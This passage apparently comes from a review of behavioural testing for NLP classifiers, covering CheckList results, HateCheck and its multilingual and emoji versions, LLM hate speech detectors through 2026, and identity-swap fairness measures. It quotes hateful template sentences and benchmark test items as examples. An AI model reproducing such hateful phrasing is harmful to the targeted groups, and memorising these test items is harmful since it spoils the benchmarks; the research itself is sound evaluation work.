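The two models differ by 0.2 points in accuracy, but by 100 points on the questions about life before and after becoming an agent.

RoBERTa's answers about two people fit the rule that a pair of questions is "duplicate" if the names come in the same order in both and "not duplicate" if the order is reversed. This rule gives the wrong answer for both active/passive tests and for the test with Joshua and Chloe. It is also wrong for symmetric relations, such as "Is Nicole related to Heather?" and "Is Heather related to Nicole?", where RoBERTa failed every case.

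One published result does not fit the rule. "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" are not duplicates, so the rule gives the right answer, yet RoBERTa's published failure rate is again 100%. The test was probably mislabeled. Luz de Araujo and Roth noticed that the released suite labeled these pairs as duplicates, and they corrected the label before using the suite. If the published figure relied on the wrong label, RoBERTa got every case right.

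The result for "accredited photographer" also needs some caution. Luz de Araujo and Roth quote a pair of questions from the Quora data about the cost of building "an basic Android app in India" and "an Android app in India". The human label is "duplicate", even though the questions differ by a modifier. The models may have learned from such labels that an extra adjective often doesn't matter. The testers' expectation is reasonable, but it is stricter than some of the labels.

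For other tests, the testers edited real question pairs. Replacing a name with the same new name in both questions should not affect whether they are duplicates, but BERT changed its answer in 11.8% of cases and RoBERTa in 9.4%. When the testers changed the name in only one question, the two were no longer duplicates, but BERT still labeled them as duplicates 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa 30.1%.

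The logic tests had lower failure rates, but they cover a basic requirement of the task. If one question duplicates another, the reverse must also be true, yet swapping the two questions changed BERT's answer 4.4% of the time and RoBERTa's 2.2%. A related test checked that if a question duplicates two others, those two also duplicate each other. BERT failed in 9.7% of cases and RoBERTa in 8.5%.

### Reading comprehension

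The reading comprehension model was a larger version of BERT trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones.

Ribeiro and colleagues then gave it passages of one to three short sentences. It failed every case in five of the 18 published tests. Three of the five cover coreference. Here are some of the mistakes:

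| Passage | Question | Model's answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser." | "Who is a journalist?" | Melissa | 100.0% |
| "Kimberly and Jennifer are friends. The former is a teacher" | "Who is a teacher?" | Jennifer | 100.0% |
| "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." | "Who is not an actor?" | Mark | 100.0% |
| "Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor." | "Who is more pessimistic?" | Jeremy | 100.0% |
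| "Logan became a farmer before Danielle did." | "Who became a farmer last?" | Logan | 82.9% |
| "There is a tiny purple box in the room." | "What size is the box?" | purple | 82.4% |
| "Richard bothers Elizabeth." | "Who is bothered?" | Richard | 60.8% |

A failure rate of 100% is worse than guessing, since tossing a coin between two names would give the right answer half the time. In the question about Aaron and Mark, the model probably ignores "not" and picks the actor. The coreference results are harder to interpret. If a test case groups two questions about the same passage and the model has to get both right, a model that always picks the same person fails every case while answering half the questions correctly. The failure rate is still informative, because such a model isn't using the pronoun, but it would not mean that every answer was wrong.

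The model did much better when the testers edited real Wikipedia material. It failed in 11.6% of cases when they added typos to the question and in 9.8% when they added an irrelevant sentence to the passage. The gap shows that a model can be fairly stable on the kind of text it learned from and still lack skills that are rarely needed for that text. It doesn't prove that artificial sentences are harder, because the tests cover different skills.

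### Later runs of the same suites

Other researchers have since run the released suites on newer models. The largest of these studies, *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023), trained 19 models separately on the Quora and SQuAD data. The models come from five families and have 60 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All 19 exceeded 89% accuracy on held-out Quora questions, but their accuracy on the CheckList suite was much lower, as low as 51% for one of the smallest.

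The duplicate-question suite has 53 tests. For each model family, the table shows how many tests the best model nearly solved and how many it largely failed. The last column shows on how many tests accuracy fell by at least ten points from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family.

| Best model in family | Tests with 95% or more correct | Tests with under 60% correct | Tests with a large drop |
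|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 15 | 1 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 24 | 12 | 1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-2-XL | 14 | 19 | 10 |
| T5-11B | 24 | 8 | 12 |

Larger models generally did better, but the gains leveled off well short of passing every test, and increasing a model's size sometimes made it worse at a particular skill. T5-11B, with about 11 billion parameters, had the fewest serious failures. Gupta and colleagues also trained two newer 13-billion-parameter models on the Quora data and saw no improvement over T5-11B.

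On seven of the tests, none of the 19 models got more than 60% right. When every model fails a test, the expected answer is worth checking first. Some of these failures look like real weaknesses, such as those on the test that pairs a question about whether someone is "an educator or an accountant" with one about whether the person is both at once. But another of the seven is the asymmetric-relations test that had the wrong label in the release. If Gupta and colleagues ran it unchanged, the models may have been right. A third test compares becoming "less hopeful" with becoming "more hopeless". In its title, the two are equivalent, but Gupta and colleagues list the expected answer as "not duplicates", which could be a misprint or another wrong label.

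For reading comprehension, Gupta and colleagues again found that models scored lower on the suite than on held-out data. *UKP-SQuARE* (2023), which describes an online tool for teaching question answering, includes a smaller comparison on a later version of SQuAD, in which BERT did worse than RoBERTa on coreference, negation and robustness.

### How to read the failure rates

The 2020 results are good evidence of specific defects. If a service misclassifies every test sentence like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", a customer should expect it to misclassify reviews with that structure. The results don't show what share of the customer's reviews it will misclassify, because the tests don't measure how often people write such sentences.

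The tests on real tweets are closer to actual use, but they have no labels, so they do not give error rates either. Amazon's 24.8% means only that adding a link or handle changed the answer in about a quarter of cases.

The published tables also show only some of the tests. Ribeiro and colleagues say they chose sentiment tests with high failure rates. They left out, for example, a simple test of names that Google's service passed every time, and tests on short sentences mentioning social groups, which the services also passed. The table for duplicate questions has 23 rows, fewer than half the tests in the released suite.

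Luz de Araujo and Roth ran similar BERT models on the complete suites, which makes it possible to estimate how much this selection matters. They report a combined score, the harmonic mean of the held-out score and the average pass rate, from which the approximate failure rate for each full suite can be calculated. The next table compares these rates with simple averages of BERT's published failure rates.

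| Task | Average in the 2020 tables | Average over the full suite |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 31% | 39% |
| Duplicate questions | 53% | 37% |
| Reading comprehension | 67% | 44% |

The duplicate-question average leaves out three tests of word order. BERT looks considerably worse in the published tables than on the full suites for duplicate questions and reading comprehension, but better for sentiment. The sentiment difference may be partly because many of the published tests are ones where the commercial services did badly and BERT did well. Luz de Araujo and Roth also scored the tests without the 0.1 tolerance, which makes some of them harder to pass, so the comparison is rough. Even on the full suites, BERT failed more than a third of the cases in an average test.

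Ranking the services by their average in the table is risky because the tests were selected. Google's has the highest failure rate of the three on eight of the 17 tests, but a different choice of tests could have favored it. Small differences also mean little. The rates in all but one row of the sentiment table are multiples of 0.2, which suggests about 500 cases per test. With that many cases, a failure rate of 7% is uncertain by about two points in either direction, so the difference between Microsoft's 7.0% and BERT's 7.6% on location swaps could be chance. The gap between 100% and 7.2% on negation at the end of a sentence is far too large to be chance.

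## How well do hate speech detectors pass functional tests?

A hate speech detector is a text classifier that labels a post as hateful or not, usually so that a platform can remove the post or send it to a human moderator. Missing a hateful post leaves its targets exposed, while wrongly flagging a post can silence its author, often a member of a targeted group. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) presented a test suite that tests for both kinds of error.

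HateCheck takes its structure from CheckList but covers a single task in much more detail. All 29 of its tests are minimum functionality tests, so a detector's pass rate on a functionality is its accuracy on the test cases for that functionality.

### From interviews to test cases

Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Protected groups are based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex, disability or sexual orientation. By this definition, "You make me sick" is abusive but not hate speech, and several of the tests depend on this distinction.

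The researchers first listed 59 functionalities to consider testing. Some came from published research on types of hate and on the known mistakes of detectors, such as flagging "I don't hate trans people". Others came from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organizations that work on online hate. The interviewees had long experience with moderation systems, though few had a technical background, and most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that systems flag people who quote a hateful post to criticize it. These complaints led to two tests of counter-speech, meaning replies that oppose hate.

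Röttger and colleagues then cut the list to 29. They dropped functionalities that involve images, other languages or the surrounding conversation, and those, such as jokes, that lack broad agreement on the right label.

Eighteen of the remaining tests contain hate in different forms, including insults, threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question, and misspellings such as "I haet {GROUP}". The other 11 contain harmless or merely rude texts that resemble hate.

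The testers wrote 3,901 cases, 3,495 of them from 460 templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. After trained annotators checked the labels, 3,728 cases remained, of which 2,563 are hateful and 1,165 are not.

### How a contrast pair exposes a rule

Röttger and colleagues wrote each non-hateful case as a contrast to a hateful one, changing as little as possible. These pairs help show what a detector reacts to. The table below applies three crude rules to sentences from the suite. One rule flags every text that names a protected group, another flags every text with strongly negative words, and the third flags only texts that have both.

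| Text | Expected label | Flag group names | Flag negative words | Flag both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate {GROUP}." | Hateful | right | right | right |
| "I love {GROUP}." | Not hateful | wrong | right | right |
| "I really can't stand cauliflower." | Not hateful | right | wrong | right |
| "No {GROUP} deserves to die." | Not hateful | wrong | wrong | wrong |

All three rules classify "I hate {GROUP}" correctly, so a correct answer on that sentence doesn't show that a detector uses the meaning of the text. A detector that flags group names fails on the sentence with "love", and one that flags negative words fails on the sentence about cauliflower. A detector that flags only the combination of the two fails only on the negated sentence. This combination is probably a good clue to hate speech in most collections of real posts, so a detector that relies on it could still have high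 held-out accuracy.

### Results for four detectors

Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT models and two commercial services. They trained one BERT model (BERT-D below) on about 25,000 labeled tweets and the other (BERT-F) on about 100,000 tweets from a different dataset. The services were Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, and SiftNinja, from the company Two Hat. They tested Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021.

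The table gives pass rates in percent for 15 of the 29 tests.

| Functionality | Expected label | BERT-D | BERT-F | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion: "I hate {GROUP}." | Hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Implicit insult: "I'd rather die than date {GROUP}." | Hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Direct threat | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 4.5 |
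| Hate with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Hate with profanity | Hateful | 82.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Hate with spaces inside words ("k i l l") | Hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Harmless profanity | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Reclaimed slur | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate: "No {GROUP} deserves to die." | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
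| Neutral statement: "I live with two {GROUP}." | Not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive statement: "I love {GROUP}." | Not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Not hateful | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 | 79.4 |
| Abuse of an individual: "You make me sick." | Not hateful | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
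| Abuse of an unprotected group: "Artists are parasites to our society." | Not hateful | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |

Perspective was right more than 95% of the time on 11 of the 18 hateful tests. It did worse on those for implicit insults, slurs and the five kinds of misspelling. But it also wrongly flagged nearly every sentence like "No {GROUP} deserves to die", and 84.4% of the cases that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. A platform that removed the posts Perspective flagged would have removed many that argue against hate.

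SiftNinja had the opposite problem, catching just 9.0% of the hateful cases. It passed most of the non-hateful tests only because it flagged so little.

The results for Perspective depend partly on the cutoff that Röttger and colleagues chose. The service returns a score, and they counted 50% or more as hateful. A higher cutoff would have flagged less counter-speech, but it could also have missed more hate.

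### Do the detectors react to keywords?

Röttger and colleagues conclude that all four detectors are too sensitive to certain keywords, at least in some contexts. The best evidence comes from slurs. A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, so a detector should flag it less often than a slur used as an insult, but none of the four did. Perspective flagged 66.0% of the hateful uses and 71.6% of the reclaimed ones, while SiftNinja flagged 50.0% of the hateful uses and 81.5% of the reclaimed ones.

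This comparison is imperfect because the two tests do not use the same set of words. The results for individual words are more convincing. The reclaimed cases use five slurs, with 15 to 19 cases for each. On one racial slur, BERT-D was right 89.5% of the time, while the other three detectors got every case wrong. On three other slurs, BERT-D got every case wrong. If the detectors were using the context, their results would not vary so much between slurs.

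A list of forbidden words cannot explain all of these results, however, because both BERT models and Perspective did well on hateful and harmless profanity. Perspective also correctly classified 84.1% of neutral statements that name a group and 84.6% of insults to individuals. These results, together with its failures on negated hate and counter-speech, suggest a rule that flags a group name combined with negative words. But that rule would not flag "I love {GROUP}", and Perspective was right on only 54.0% of such positive statements. The tests can therefore rule out some explanations, but they cannot establish which rule a detector follows.

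The tests also give only indirect evidence of why a detector fails. Its training data may have contained few examples of counter-speech, or its design may be unable to represent the difference between counter-speech and hate speech. Results for the two BERT models suggest that data matter a great deal. The models have the same design but different training data, and BERT-D passed 20.6% of the neutral statements while BERT-F passed 58.7%.

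### Differences between target groups

HateCheck has the same 421 template cases for each of the seven groups, so differences in accuracy between groups come from the group name alone. BERT-D was right on 34.9% of the cases about women, compared with 69.1% to 73.9% for the other groups. BERT-F did worst on cases about disabled people, at 37.1%, followed by women at 52.3% and immigrants at 58.9%. It scored between 69% and 75% for the other four groups.

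Perspective's accuracy ranged only from 79.6% to 80.8% across groups. This is reassuring but does not prove equal treatment, because the figure pools hateful and harmless sentences. A detector could flag both kinds more often for one group and still have the same overall accuracy.

### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the suite to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with 36,582 cases in all. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research wrote the cases, starting from the English ones rather than translating them literally.

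The team dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They also replaced some of the spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin, for example with Arabic written in the Latin-based chat alphabet and Mandarin written in Pinyin. Templates needed more slots in languages with grammatical gender and case. In German, for example, a group's name can change with its role in the sentence. The seven groups also vary by language, and the Hindi suite includes lower-caste people.

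The team then trained XLM-T, a multilingual model, on hate speech data in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. They report macro-F1, the average of the model's scores on the hateful and non-hateful classes. Each score drops when the model misses texts in that class or wrongly assigns texts to it. XLM-T reached 84.7 out of 100 on held-out Spanish data but only 69.5 on the Spanish test suite.

XLM-T's errors resemble those of the English detectors. Its pass rate ranged from 10.0% (Hindi) to 43.6% (Mandarin) on negated hate, and from 10.3% (Arabic) to 61.4% (Polish) on counter-speech that quotes hate. The Polish result is less impressive because XLM-T also missed more of the plainest hate in Polish than in any other language. Surprisingly, its best overall score was in Mandarin, for which it had no hate speech training data.

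Ng, Prakash and colleagues (2024) adapted the tests to Singapore in *SGHateCheck*, which covers Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, the local colloquial English. They started from the existing multilingual suite for Mandarin. For the other three languages, they used machine translation for many first drafts, which bilingual translators then corrected or rewrote. Local experts chose the target groups and slurs. The tests again omit reclaimed slurs, and the Malay and Tamil versions have no misspelling tests.

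Most of the five language models trained on existing hate speech datasets did well on held-out data. On the new test suite, the models trained only on English data labeled almost everything as non-hateful. On average, they correctly classified 98.1% of the non-hateful cases but only 10.8% of the hateful ones. Adding Mandarin and Malay training data raised accuracy on hateful cases to 41.3% but lowered it on non-hateful cases to 78.4%. In Tamil, the models still identified only 5.8% of the hateful cases.

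The two models that were best at finding hate, Mistral and SeaLLM, were right on at most 21.9% of the counter-speech that quotes it.

A later suite, *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Models did worst on tests with local slang and also struggled with implicit hate and counter-speech.

### Emoji

In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) present HatemojiCheck, a test suite for hate that uses emoji. They based its seven functionalities on earlier research and a sample of 3,295 tweets. An emoji may replace the group name, the threatening verb or the insult, or turn a neutral sentence into a hostile one. Of the 3,930 test cases, 1,804 are contrasts made by small edits, such as replacing the emoji with words or replacing the protected group with "pizza".

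Perspective was right on only 14% of sentences in which an emoji stands for the targeted group, as in "I hate" followed by a picture of a woman. It was right on 98% of the same sentences when words named the group. It got every case wrong when emoji replaced both the group and the hostile word.

The contrasts also show that one of Perspective's moderate scores was misleading. It correctly flagged 73% of cases like "My new manager is {GROUP}" followed by a negative emoji, which makes the sentence hateful. But when Kirk and colleagues removed the emoji, leaving a neutral sentence, Perspective still flagged about two-thirds of the cases (35% accuracy), so much of the 73% probably reflects the group name rather than the emoji.

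In this suite, Perspective also missed hate and wrongly flagged posts at different rates for different groups, with particular imbalances for women and disabled people. Its similar accuracy across groups on HateCheck therefore does not show that it treats them alike.

Missing training data seems to explain much of the weakness with emoji. Kirk and colleagues had annotators write posts with emoji that would fool a detector. Training a new version on about 2,000 such posts raised accuracy on the suite from 77.9% to 87.9%, but two further rounds brought no improvement.

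### Language models as detectors, 2023 to 2025

A large language model can classify posts without training on labeled examples if the user describes the task in a prompt and asks for a label. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Pandey and Mukherjee, 2023) tried this with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The prompt defined hate speech much as HateCheck does and asked for "Yes" or "No".

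GPT-3.5 passed at least 97% of the cases in each of the 18 English tests of hateful content. Almost all its errors were on the non-hateful contrasts, where it classified 78.6% of cases correctly. Its overall English score of 89.2 is the average of its accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases, as the results by functionality show, although Das and colleagues call it a macro-F1. The actual macro-F1 would be about 91.

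The next table compares the pass rates (%) of Perspective and GPT-3.5 on non-hateful tests with those of three open models. The figures for the open models come from average error rates in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025).

| Functionality | Perspective | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6 | 41.0 | 6.3 | 23.4 | 15.2 |
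| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 18.4 | 59.6 | 19.5 | 57.9 | 31.1 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4 | 75.3 | 29.3 | over 77 | 51.7 |
| Negated hate | 3.8 | 91.0 | 63.1 | over 77 | 78.1 |
| Abuse of individuals | 84.6 | 58.5 | 38.0 | 66.4 | 55.6 |

The four language models did far better than Perspective on negation, but each did worst on quoted counter-speech, where Llama-3 flagged nearly every case. All four did worse than Perspective on abuse of individuals because they often treated personal insults as hate speech.

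GPT-3.5 was weaker in other languages, passing 31.1% of the cases of counter-speech that quotes hate speech in Spanish, 8.2% in Hindi and 1.4% in Arabic. On HatemojiCheck, it passed 97.5% of the cases where emoji stand for groups, which Perspective had handled poorly, but only 63.9% of those where a cheerful emoji followed a hateful sentence.

### The newest scores

The best models from 2026 get nearly all of the English suite right. In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) ran all 3,728 cases through ten detectors and gave most of them a definition of hate speech based on HateCheck's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had a macro-F1 of 97.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 97.4. Jev, a hosted model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, reached 96.0 at about 3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Several small open models scored far lower, between 48 and 79.

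The definition in the prompt probably made the task easier for some models. It specified that a slur alone does not make a text hateful and that counter-speech should be interpreted by its meaning, and several of the contrasts test these distinctions. But Jev's score was almost the same without the definition. HateCheck may also have been in the models' training data, since the suite has been public for years, and Paschalides and colleagues could not rule this out. A macro-F1 of 97.6 still means roughly 75 to 80 wrong answers, which could be concentrated in one or two functionalities.

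Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, report September 2026 tests of four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The average of each model's accuracy on hateful cases and its accuracy on non-hateful cases was between 95.3% and 96.6%, compared with 89.2% for GPT-3.5.

Hate speech detectors still wrongly flag some counter-speech that quotes hate speech, but much less often than they used to. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 cases, for a pass rate of 84.4%. Some of its explanations described the hateful phrase as a quotation, but it flagged the text anyway.

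Reclaimed slurs also still cause errors. They account for 8 of the 13 harmless texts about Black people that GLM flagged. *HateCheck* has only 81 cases of reclaimed slurs, but *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit devoted to the problem, found similar errors with three slurs. Even systems that recognized reclaimed uses reasonably well tended to rate them as hateful or toxic. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed example as harmful.

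All four models in Wang and Song's study gave the wrong answer on the same 26 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent. In 24 of these, the target was an individual or an unprotected group, as in "You are human garbage." The models seem to apply a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does. Whether this is a defect depends on the platform's rules, since many moderators would want to catch such posts under a category other than hate speech.

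The gap for women is harder to excuse. Wang and Song tested models on hateful sentences that differed only in the group name, and found that Hy4 missed hate against women 8.3 percentage points more often than hate against the other six groups. For DeepSeek, the difference was 4.4 points. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as non-hateful, calling it personal dislike of one individual, but flagged the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group.

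## Does swapping an identity term reveal unfair treatment?

A tester can check whether a classifier treats social groups alike by replacing one identity term (a word that names a group) with another and comparing the outputs. Swapping people's names works the same way. If a toxicity classifier scores "Some people are gay" far higher than "Some people are straight", the changed word must be the cause. This is an invariance test, and researchers were using it before CheckList gave it that name. The test needs no information about who wrote a text. But someone has to decide that the two sentences should get the same score, and equal scores are only one of several definitions of fair treatment.

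### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labeled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

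The cause was in the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so on these figures more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model can reduce its training errors by treating the word as a sign of toxicity.

To measure the effect, Dixon and colleagues put about 50 identity terms into templates. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic ("I hate all {IDENTITY}") and half not ("I am a {IDENTITY} person, ask me anything"). For each term *t*, they calculated the false positive rate FPR<sub>t</sub>, which is the share of non-toxic sentences that the model flags. They then added up the distances from the overall rate:

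Σ |FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub>|

Dixon and colleagues then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing passages that contained the worst-affected terms. The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94. When they added the same number of random passages instead, the sum was 77.72, so the choice of passages mattered. With about 50 terms, the sum for one model cannot exceed about 50, so the published figures probably add up ten training runs. If so, the average distance per term fell from about 15 percentage points to just over 10. Performance on ordinary held-out comments barely changed.

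The same paper distinguishes bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a model scores comments too high when they contain the word "gay", a website that deletes every comment above some score makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first, before publication, those comments may appear earlier than others.

The sums also depend on the cutoff for calling a comment toxic. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues later proposed measures that need no cutoff because they compare the distribution of scores across groups.

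### Names in sentiment analysis

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) uses 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with {PERSON} was {EMOTION WORD}". {PERSON} could be "my mom", "my dad", or a first name common among African Americans or European Americans. Fifty teams in a 2018 competition on rating emotion in tweets ran their systems on these sentences without knowing the sentences' purpose, and submitted 219 sets of results.

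The published counts add up to 167 of the 219 submissions (76%) giving consistently higher scores to one gender, and 186 (85%) to one race. Most submissions rated sentences with African American names as angrier, sadder and more fearful, and those with European American names as more joyful and positive. The direction for gender varied by emotion, with more submissions giving higher fear scores to sentences about men, and higher joy and anger scores to sentences about women.

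These differences were mostly small. In the submissions with a consistent gender or race difference, they averaged 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, although a single gender swap could change a score by as much as 0.34. Whether a consistent difference of 0.03 matters depends on how the scores are used.

A test for consistent differences can also miss erratic ones. For anger, the 12 submissions with no significant gender difference changed their scores by about 0.04 per swap, but the changes went in both directions and canceled out. The submissions that Kiritchenko and Mohammad count as biased changed theirs by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the 12 were also poor at rating real tweets.

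In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. The highest and lowest toxicity scores for the same comment differed by 0.10 to 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For sentiment, the difference was 0.36 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. Depending on the cutoff, changing the name could flip the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labeled toxic.

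Some of the score differences that Prabhakaran and colleagues report are hard to defend. The toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. But they acknowledge that names carry meaning, so "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores. They argue that averages over many varied comments still indicate bias. That is reasonable for averages, but a single changed score proves little unless one also reads the sentence.

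*Automated Ableism* (2023) applied the same measures to words for disability. It reports that adding some of these terms to a sentence lowered the sentence's sentiment score by 0.25 in VADER and by 0.21 in TextBlob, two sentiment analysis tools.

### CheckList's fairness tests

Ribeiro and colleagues used the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}", which produces sentences such as "I am a black woman." The three commercial services correctly labeled these sentences "neutral" every time. BERT always labeled them "negative" when the protected term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and "positive" when it was "Asian" or "straight". Training on only two labels explains why BERT never predicted "neutral", but not why its prediction depended on the group.

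Ribeiro and colleagues warn that passing shows only that the services are "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests", not that they are fair.

They also found a gender effect in the reading comprehension model, using passages that say one person does not have a certain job and another does. The names below stand for lists of male and female names.

| Passage | Question | Right answer | Failure rate |
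|---|---|---|---|
| "John is not a doctor, Mary is." | "Who is a doctor?" | Mary | 89.1% |
| "Mary is not a doctor, John is." | "Who is a doctor?" | John | 3.2% |
| "John is not a secretary, Mary is." | "Who is a secretary?" | Mary | 4.0% |
| "Mary is not a secretary, John is." | "Who is a secretary?" | John | 60.5% |

The model mostly picked the man as the doctor and the woman as the secretary, whatever the passage said. If it had ignored "not" and picked the first person, it would have failed all four rows. Pooling the two doctor rows in equal numbers would give a failure rate of about 46%, which looks like guessing and hides the gender pattern.

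### Counterfactual token fairness

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, turned the swap into a general measure called counterfactual token fairness. Let f(x) be a model's score for text x, and let Φ(x) be the set of texts made by replacing an identity term in x with each of the other terms on a list. The model satisfies the definition if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x and every x′ in Φ(x), where ε is a small tolerance. The size of the violation for one text is the average gap:

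gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ(x)

The gap for a whole dataset is the average gap over the texts that contain an identity term. Garg and colleagues published their baseline toxicity model's scores for five short sentences, which are enough for a worked example.

| Sentence | Toxicity score | Average gap to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| "Some people are gay" | 0.98 | 0.780 |
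| "Some people are Muslim" | 0.46 | 0.390 |
| "Some people are Jewish" | 0.28 | 0.345 |
| "Some people are Christian" | 0.04 | 0.405 |
| "Some people are straight" | 0.02 | 0.420 |

For the first sentence, the differences are 0.52, 0.70, 0.94 and 0.96, which average 0.78. The mean of these averages over all five sentences is 0.468. The sentence about straight people has the second-largest average difference, even though its score is the most accurate of the five. A large difference therefore doesn't show which score is wrong.

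Garg and colleagues tried three ways to shrink the gap. Blindness replaces every listed identity term with the same placeholder, so the model cannot tell the groups apart. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with swapped terms and the original labels. Counterfactual logit pairing adds a penalty to the training objective for each pair of texts:

λ · |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here g is the model's score before conversion to a probability, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against ordinary errors.

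They trained the models on Wikipedia comments, using 35 identity terms for the three methods, and held out others to test whether the improvement extended to them. They measured the gaps on short non-toxic comments from another forum. The last two columns give the average difference between identity terms in the share of toxic comments the model flags and in the share of non-toxic comments it does not flag.

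| Method | Swap gap, 35 training terms | Swap gap, held-out terms | Difference in toxic comments caught | Difference in harmless comments left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

Blindness and logit pairing nearly eliminated the gap for the training terms without reducing overall performance. For the held-out terms, blindness did almost nothing and logit pairing helped only a little. A tester who reuses the training terms would see a near-perfect result and miss the gap that remains for other terms.

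As with any invariance test, a model can also pass by being equally wrong about every group. With blindness, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both score 0.61, so a site with a cutoff of 0.5 would flag both. Logit pairing also has a gap of zero, but it gives both sentences 0.14, so the site would flag neither.

### When the swap changes the meaning

The measure assumes that the original and the edited text deserve the same score. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs that deserve different scores. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. The same problem arises when a comment uses a stereotype that exists for one group but not for the other. Requiring equal scores for such pairs could harm the group that the insult targets, because the model would have to ignore the word that makes the comment offensive.

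Garg and colleagues could not detect asymmetric pairs automatically, so they concentrated on non-toxic comments. They reasoned that asymmetry is less common there because most swaps leave a harmless comment harmless. This is only a rule of thumb, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" can become toxic when the swap turns the phrase into "white power".

Their error analysis suggests that logit pairing can make a model miss toxic comments when the toxicity depends on the identity term. Among test comments with identity terms, the model with the strongest logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that swapping the identity term could change the correct label. The new model also caught 20 toxic comments that the baseline had missed, none of which had asymmetric counterfactuals.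 Applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments during training did not fix this, because the model still learned to treat the identity terms as near-synonyms everywhere.

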